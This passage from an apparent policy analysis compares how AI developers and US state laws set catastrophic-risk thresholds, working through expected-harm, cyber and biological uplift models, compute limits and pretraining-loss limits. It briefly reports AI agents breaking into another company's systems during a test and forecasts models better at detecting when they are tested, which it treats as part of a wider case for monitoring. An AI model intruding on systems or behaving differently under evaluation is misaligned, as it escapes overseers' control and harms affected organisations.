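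Developers also sell different products. Meta rates a model's risk according to whether it plans to release it to closed users, to a limited group, or with open weights that anyone can download. That distinction would matter much less to a company that never releases weights. Magic wrote its policy with coding models in mind. A single threshold for all of them might make one company test for a danger its product hardly poses and fail to cover another company's main risk.

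A common threshold could also leave every developer with a poor test. In 2026 OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI could do this without anyone's permission, but if several companies had written an ExploitBench score into a shared rule, they would have had to renegotiate the rule or keep using a test that could no longer tell strong models apart.

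The best evidence for this position is that developers have learned from one another. In 2025 OpenAI adopted reports on capabilities and safeguards that parallel Anthropic's, and it drew partly on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track. The six companies in the Forum's survey arrived at the same concern about novices and biological weapons without anyone imposing it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If regulators had set the terms in 2023, they would probably have chosen worse ones. But the companies have so far converged on which dangers to worry about, which is easier than agreeing on where to set the thresholds.

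Self-set thresholds can also delay a product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cyber attacks, and extended its monitoring of the model. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra had become the first model to reach that level. The threshold was not the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Even so, OpenAI publicly reported that an unreleased product had crossed its own threshold, which put the company at some disadvantage.

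### What outsiders cannot tell

Outsiders had to trust OpenAI for nearly every step of that decision. The wording of the Critical threshold includes "many hardened real-world critical systems". In the expert-led tests that OpenAI described, Astra broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether two kinds of software amount to "many" systems, and it chose the more cautious reading. A company with the same results and a tighter launch schedule could have chosen the less cautious reading without breaking any rule.

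OpenAI also judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient. Its framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it announced in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but readers could not check them against the framework OpenAI had published in 2025, because it contained no Critical standard.

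Soon after that framework appeared, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this kind of weakness. It objects that OpenAI hardly discusses which tests it will use or how sure it must be of the answer, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, given what happened with Astra, but the post is right that an operational definition is missing, as it is for most of the thresholds in the table above.

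Comparing companies is harder still. No one could look up whether Anthropic's best model had also reached OpenAI's Critical level, because Anthropic has no corresponding level. Outside audits might establish that each company had applied its own threshold honestly, but they would not show which model was more dangerous, because the thresholds differ.

New laws have so far added definitions without replacing the developers' own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that uses the terms of Californian and European law. Anthropic also handles California's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate document. A company can therefore have both a voluntary and a legal definition of much the same danger.

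The lack of a common measure is a problem for the developers too, because some of their promises depend on what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk". Google likewise warned, in the version of its framework that the Forum surveyed, that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

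To use such a clause, a company has to know how its rival's model compares with its own. Anthropic expects that it often won't be able to tell whether the conditions have been met for its own promises that depend on competitors, and that it will have to use its "best judgment". This is probably the most persuasive argument against letting each developer set its own thresholds, because it comes from the developers' own policies and doesn't assume that any of them is acting in bad faith.

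### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that the company was to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

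On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy in two parts. One part sets out what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

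That is a serious argument, and it would apply to any company in Anthropic's position. But it is about competition and involves no new measurement of what models can do. A threshold that a company can relax when its rivals don't follow is weakest when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

The wording of the thresholds has changed as well. The 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, while the July 2026 table covers only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic has published four more versions of the policy since February, making five in less than five months. The board must approve each change, and the company publishes the new text with a list of differences.

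OpenAI has also changed its thresholds. In April 2025 it reduced its levels to High and Critical and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

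Metrologists change their definitions too, but when the National Bureau of Standards changed the yard in 1959, it could state the difference as 2 parts in a million, and anyone with an old gauge could convert its length. Anthropic's higher biological threshold used to refer to substantial help for "moderately resourced state programs" and now refers to replacing one of a few hundred specialists. Nobody can calculate which of these a model would reach first, so nobody outside the company can say whether the threshold went up or down.

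## Deriving one threshold from an agreed level of harm

Words like "significant" and "meaningful" leave open how much help is too much. One proposal is for developers and governments to first agree how much expected harm is too much, then calculate how capable a model must be to cause it. Two companies that accepted the same limit and the same calculation would get the same threshold.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, took the idea of limiting risk itself from other industries. They noticed that AI companies seemed to set limits only on capabilities. A limit on risk could decide directly whether a company may release a model, or it could help the company choose its capability threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try the second approach for several companies at once. They want a common minimum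 threshold and a shared way of measuring it, and any company could still set a stricter threshold for itself.

### The harm figures in three state laws

Three American states have already agreed on a harm figure. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

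New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "critical harm" and set a different level, 100 people.

| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
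| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

New York changed its wording to match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first version and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), confirms that New York copied the term and the requirements around it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted version "virtually identical" to the other two. The three laws also share a figure for training compute, though only Illinois's requires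 a yearly outside audit.

Governor Hochul said the New York law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Like the 1959 agreement, the law removed a small difference between two governments' definitions, but the new yard fell between the old ones, whereas New York adopted California's figure. New York also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law. Legislators won back some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

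The figure of 50 people seems to be a political choice, since California changed the number between drafts. A California State Assembly analysis of one draft gives more than 100 people, and its analysis of a later draft gives more than 50. Legislators could make that change without measuring anything. OpenAI's level for severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a company and a state can still disagree widely about how much harm is too much.

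None of the three laws gives a probability. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", but a one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar incident is a very different risk from a one-in-a-million chance. Because the laws leave capability thresholds to developers, two developers can use the same legal definition and still set different thresholds.

### From a harm figure to a capability threshold

Expected harm combines how bad an event is with how often it is likely to happen. For one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate it as

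expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They do the calculation with and without the model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year and that each success does $20 million of damage. Using the model raises the success rate from 1 percent to 4 percent.

Without the model: 1,000 × 0.01 × $20 million = $200 million

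With the model: 1,000 × 0.04 × $20 million = $800 million

The model adds $600 million a year. Now suppose that the parties have agreed to tolerate at most $400 million of added harm. To find the threshold, solve for the chance of success, p, at which the added harm reaches that limit:

1,000 × (p − 0.01) × $20 million = $400 million, so p = 0.03

A model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate to at least 3 percent. The model in the example raises it to 4 percent, so it crosses the threshold.

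But perhaps the experts can agree only that the number of attempts lies between 300 and 3,000, which makes this one input uncertain by a factor of ten.

| Attempts per year (invented) | Success rate at which a model crosses the threshold | Verdict on a model that gives 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.7 percent | Below |
| 1,000 | 3.0 percent | Above |
| 3,000 | 1.7 percent | Above |

The increase that a model may cause is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts lowers it from 6.7 percentage points to 0.67. Two companies could agree on the harm limit, the formula and the test result, and still reach opposite verdicts because they assumed different numbers of attempts.

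The conditions of release also matter. If the company offered the model only to vetted customers, and this cut the added harm from $600 million to $60 million, the model would be well within the limit. Most company thresholds describe only what a model can do, so they cannot account for this difference.

### The cyber model

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to ten types of cyber attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report theirs. They divide the $500 billion among the ten types, then estimate how many extra attempts a model would cause and how often those would succeed.

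Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. For phishing they assume 80 million attempts a year, 20 percent more because of the model, a 12 percent success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of damage per success:

80,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume that the model adds 10 percent to a base of 50,000 attempts, that 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed, and that each success does $4 million of damage, which makes $12 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year, counting only the extra attempts. If existing phishers also used the model and raised their success rate from 10 to 12 percent, phishing alone would add another $16 billion.

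The harm is multiplied by a factor that accounts for release conditions and equals 1 when any customer can use the model over the internet.

| How the company releases the model | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights that anyone can download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
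| Use inside the company only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Open weights score highest because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The factor for vetted access depends on the attacker. Few petty criminals would pass an identity check, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate business.

The calculation also gives a target for safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. This target is more useful than a promise of "appropriate safeguards" because an auditor with enough access could try to measure it.

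The $1 billion figure comes from the state laws and fits the calculation badly. In the laws it applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for a year, and nearly three quarters of that total comes from phishing, fraud and common malware that cost each victim relatively little. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference. The laws also count a cyber attack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which excludes much ordinary crime by people using a model as a tool. The method starts from a yearly limit on expected harm, and nobody has agreed on one yet.

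### How far the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection is that the answer depends on inputs that are mostly guesses, and Anterola and colleagues largely concede this. They call their values "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting estimates. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the release factors. Every dollar figure scales with that total, so uncertainty about the total alone could put the estimate for public access anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

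Two methods give different values for one input, the success rate for attacks on large companies. In a test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, which gives 60 percent. Multiplying estimates for each stage of such an attack gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh as much. The paper uses the higher figure and flags the discrepancy as an open question.

They also leave out defence. AI can help companies find flaws and block phishing, and it probably helps most against the common attacks that make up most of the total. If it cancelled 75 percent of the added harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

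They reply that one conclusion still holds despite all of this: public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year. It holds across the values they try, but they don't vary the assumed growth in attacks, which is 10 to 20 percent for the types that matter most and for which they cite no evidence. To reverse the conclusion, the assumed growth would have to be nearly 70 times too high at the central estimate, or about 14 times too high at the low end of the cybercrime estimate.

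Estimates of cyber harm can at least be checked against real-world figures. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) multiply ten ransomware gangs by 200 attacks per gang a year, a 6.4 percent success rate and $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, to get about $102 million a year. They calculate that each gang member would then bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, against perhaps $30,000 for a Russian cyber professional in legal work, which they find plausible. An income of $50 or $50 million would have shown them that something in the estimate was wrong.

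Specialists are cautious about how far such methods have come. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which supplies the six-step method that Anterola and colleagues follow, calls attempts to quantify AI risk "still nascent". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive modelling as "still in its infancy". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores", because one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios that a single number hides.

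A company that writes "significantly help" is also guessing, but readers can't see its guesses. If the guesses are written down, a critic can say which one is wrong and how that affects the result. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but a weaker reason to put its result in a rule, where people would soon forget that different guesses could easily have produced $14 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

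### A cyber threshold that does not come from the calculation

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this simulation to test successive models. A model crosses the lowest level if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The testers must fix the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. The token budget matters because models get further when they can process more text, and nobody has found the point at which this stops.

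They chose the first complete attack because no model had managed one before 2026, and because a yes-or-no line is easier to defend than a success rate of, say, 5 percent. Both reasons are sensible, but neither involves an agreed level of harm. By their own estimates, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds about $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing and fraud. Taking the $1 billion limit literally would therefore mean setting the threshold far lower, at models that fail this test every time.

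A single lucky attempt can satisfy the statistical rule, which was meant to prevent that. The paper requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but it is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 percent. A model that can complete the attack one time in 20 also has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The number of attempts is therefore part of the threshold, and the paper doesn't propose a number.

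Even so, their account of two models from April 2026 shows what a common threshold could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six. OpenAI rated its model High and added safeguards, as its framework required. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing in response to the stronger result. Under the proposed rule, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

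Both models crossed this line three months before the proposal appeared, so the line can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Anterola and colleagues sketch higher levels for models that find unknown flaws on their own or break into well-defended targets. They suggest testing the ability to find and exploit flaws with 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, but give no pass mark.

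### Why there is no biological threshold yet

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Where an attacker has alternative routes, such as different ways to obtain material, they calculate the chance that at least one works. Two independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 19 percent chance overall (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A model that ignored the second route would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

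A model that knows a great deal of biology may add little risk, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If novices already succeeded at planning 80 percent of the time, perfect advice could multiply their overall chance by at most 1.25, and the physical and hands-on stages would still stop most of them. But if they succeeded at planning only 10 percent of the time, good advice could multiply their overall chance several times, although it might remain small. The added risk therefore depends on how well people plan without a model. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and biological design software to weaken the physical barriers.

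They stop before calculating any harm. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that no one can estimate their frequency, success rate or damage from past cases. Experts can give opinions on each stage, but nobody can check those opinions the way Barrett and colleagues checked theirs against a gang's income.

They describe the form a threshold would take without setting one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and many computer simulations would combine their estimates. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded an agreed factor. If that factor were a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, for example, a one-in-ten probability of a doubling would be enough. The improvement would have to come from the stages that hold attackers back today.

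The necessary estimates don't exist. The nearest evidence comes from trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's written protocols. The improvement factor was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

Agreeing on wording would not be enough to set a common threshold, even though the companies' lower biological thresholds resemble one another. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, "at face value", many models already gave the kind of help its higher threshold described, but it did not think those models posed the danger it had in mind. It has since reworded the threshold. The level of harm is not settled for biological risks either. Anterola and colleagues focus on mass-casualty attacks, so their threshold could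 miss an attack that kills 60 people, which the state laws count as catastrophic.

### Why the AI research threshold uses the rate of progress

Automated AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner and make models harder to understand or control. But it has no particular victim or method of attack, and no precedent from which to estimate the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore set aside expected harm and look for a threshold that the companies have already implicitly accepted. They propose that a model crosses this threshold if it makes AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

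The figure comes from OpenAI's Critical level, with "several months" taken to mean three. They argue that it matches Anthropic's doubling over a year, if one counts only the progress beyond what the old pace would have brought:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 extra months of progress

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 extra months of progress

Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either. But the equivalence holds only at those exact durations. A company that tripled its pace for two years would gain 48 extra months of progress without ever crossing the common threshold. It would have crossed Anthropic's in the first year if automation plausibly explained the change.

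They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take a company's newest leading model and one released at least three months earlier, and divide the difference in their scores by the time between their releases. They compare this rate with the company's trend over a fixed past period, because a moving baseline would hide steady acceleration.

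For Mythos Preview they use Anthropic's own version of the index, on which the model scored 161. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points per year

The earlier trend, based on just two Claude models, was about 16.4 points per year. The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

Outsiders can repeat this arithmetic, which they can't do for most of the companies' own thresholds. But the index cannot show why progress sped up. A company might simply have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress is worrying whatever its cause, which is reasonable, though it makes their threshold broader than the ones they set out to combine. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, because outsiders usually know when a model came out but not when the company finished it. And by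 the time a company crossed the threshold, it would already have made 15 months of ordinary progress in three.

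## Setting one limit on training compute or prediction error

Anterola and colleagues need scores from many benchmarks to tell how fast a company is progressing. The laboratories that fixed the yard only had to choose a number for one quantity. Training compute or pretraining loss might serve the same purpose for AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and the European Union and three American states already have limits for it in law. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for common limits.

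### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer whose model crosses either threshold must do things such as assess its models and report serious incidents, but crossing it doesn't mean that the model is dangerous.

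Compute appealed to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is over the European threshold and under the American one.

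When legislators chose these numbers, models trained with more compute were also fairly reliably more capable. In the AI Act's preamble, compute is treated as one approximation of capability, and the number is expected to change. The American figure originated in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which put it above the European threshold but below the American one.

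A computing operation is almost as well defined as a millimetre, but the laws differ on which operations to count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. The AI Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

A bigger problem is that developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These include some that were the most capable of their time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied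 there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss some very capable models, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the recommendation more credible, although outsiders can't check the comparison while other developers keep their figures secret.

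Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If better methods let developers train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁵ to cover the same models, and to 10²⁴ after another tenfold improvement. By then it would also cover many smaller developers. backslashN raises a related concern about proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model no longer needs a large cluster, inspectors may miss it.

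Pretraining loss partly avoids this difficulty, because a better training method lowers a model's loss even when the developer uses no more compute. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reproduces the comment.

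### How to calculate pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the broadest stage, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To measure how well it has learned, the developer gives it text that was not in its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. In symbols, for N tokens,

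loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Suppose that a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Then

loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) ÷ 3 = 0.767

A perfect predictor would give each token that actually comes next a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

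Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. A loss of 0.693 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The loss of 0.904 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o gives a perplexity of about 2.5.

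As Raschka points out, none of this measures whether a model can complete a task. But predicting text well requires more than grammar. For example, being able to do a calculation helps a model predict the calculation's last line.

### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes less space to store. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression, so prediction error (loss) could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence.

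OpenAI has used the measure internally since at least 2019, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), which summarizes Pachocki's interview with MIT Technology Review. Pachocki considers it better than ordinary benchmarks, which are open to interpretation and which developers can game. In the interview, he also warned, much as Anthropic had, against one company slowing down alone.

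On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased internal model. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. In that range, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens is about one half, compared with about 40 percent for GPT-4o. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them.

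Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Since a lower loss means better prediction, a limit on loss would be a level that developers promise not to go below until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

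Pachocki forecasts that new abilities will appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't propose that range as a limit or say at what loss developers should stop. After some early criticism, three of his colleagues replied that OpenAI was not yet making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

He concedes four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list by name:

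- Losses are difficult to compare between developers.
- A loss is detached from tests that someone could act on. Knowing that a model has a loss of 0.75 doesn't tell anybody whether it can break into a bank.
- Loss does not account for advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so it is unclear how much further models can improve.

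Because of the second problem, legislators have no basis for choosing a number. They can debate whether 50 deaths is the right figure for a catastrophe, but nobody can yet say what harm begins at a loss of 0.70. The legislators who chose 10²⁶ operations had the same difficulty. The parties to the 1959 agreement did not, because the length they chose for the yard, 0.9144 metre, didn't have to correspond to any level of danger.

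Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too dismissive of a first proposal, but OpenAI has not yet named a number at which it would stop its own work.

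### The sudden fall in 2026

The data may matter more than the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses and estimated from the data where the lines meet.

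| Period | Fall in loss per year | Time to fall by 0.02 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | about 0.022 | about 11 months |
| From February 2026 | about 0.156 | under 7 weeks |

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Cotra and colleagues left the unreleased model out of the fit. The last column, calculated from their rates, shows what the change would mean for a limit. Pachocki's range is 0.02 wide, so at the old rate developers would have had most of a year to study models within it before newer models fell below it. At the new rate they would have less than two months.

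It is less clear that the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been catching up, in which case the steep part of the curve would be a single jump spread over a few releases. Outsiders widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The data are consistent with this explanation, since OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

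Anthropic's newest unreleased model, from November 2026, also had a sharply lower loss and scored well above the company's best released model on general ability, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). One model is weak evidence of a trend, but it makes an explanation purely internal to OpenAI less likely.

Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change.

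Capability indices such as Epoch's show no such break in 2026. On 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they spend on reasoning. The Swedish site Techkoll summarises the suggestion in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For now, 2026 looks like a turning point on one reasonable measure but not on the other, and a limit based on loss would become urgent much sooner than one based on an index.

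### Why two developers' losses cannot be compared

Differences in tokens matter even more between companies. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each developer chooses its own set. GPT-3 used about 50,000 different tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If a developer cuts text into smaller pieces, its model makes more predictions, but each is easier on average. For example, "ology" is easy to predict after "metr".

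Since loss is an average per token, smaller tokens make it lower. Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect, because a file has the same number of bytes whatever tokens a developer uses:

loss per byte = loss per token × tokens ÷ bytes

Suppose that two developers test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
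| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total loss | 200 | 224 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.224 |

A's model predicted the text better, even though B's has the lower loss per token. A common limit of 0.70 per token would stop B immediately but let A continue until its loss per byte fell to 0.175. The equivalent limit for B would be about 0.547 per token.

On the day Pachocki published, Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so any fixed limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI's staff answered that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim fairly complains that a good-faith proposal for a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting.

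The companies also measure loss on different texts, each using its own data. OpenAI tests on its own code, which is full of repeated names and fixed patterns, so a model could easily have a lower loss there than on a novel. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Even the slopes can be compared only roughly, because changing the unit stretches or shrinks a curve as well as moving it.

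Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared text. If developers reported loss per byte on that text, a developer could no longer change its result just by choosing longer tokens, and one company's 0.20 would mean the same as another's.

Other problems would remain:

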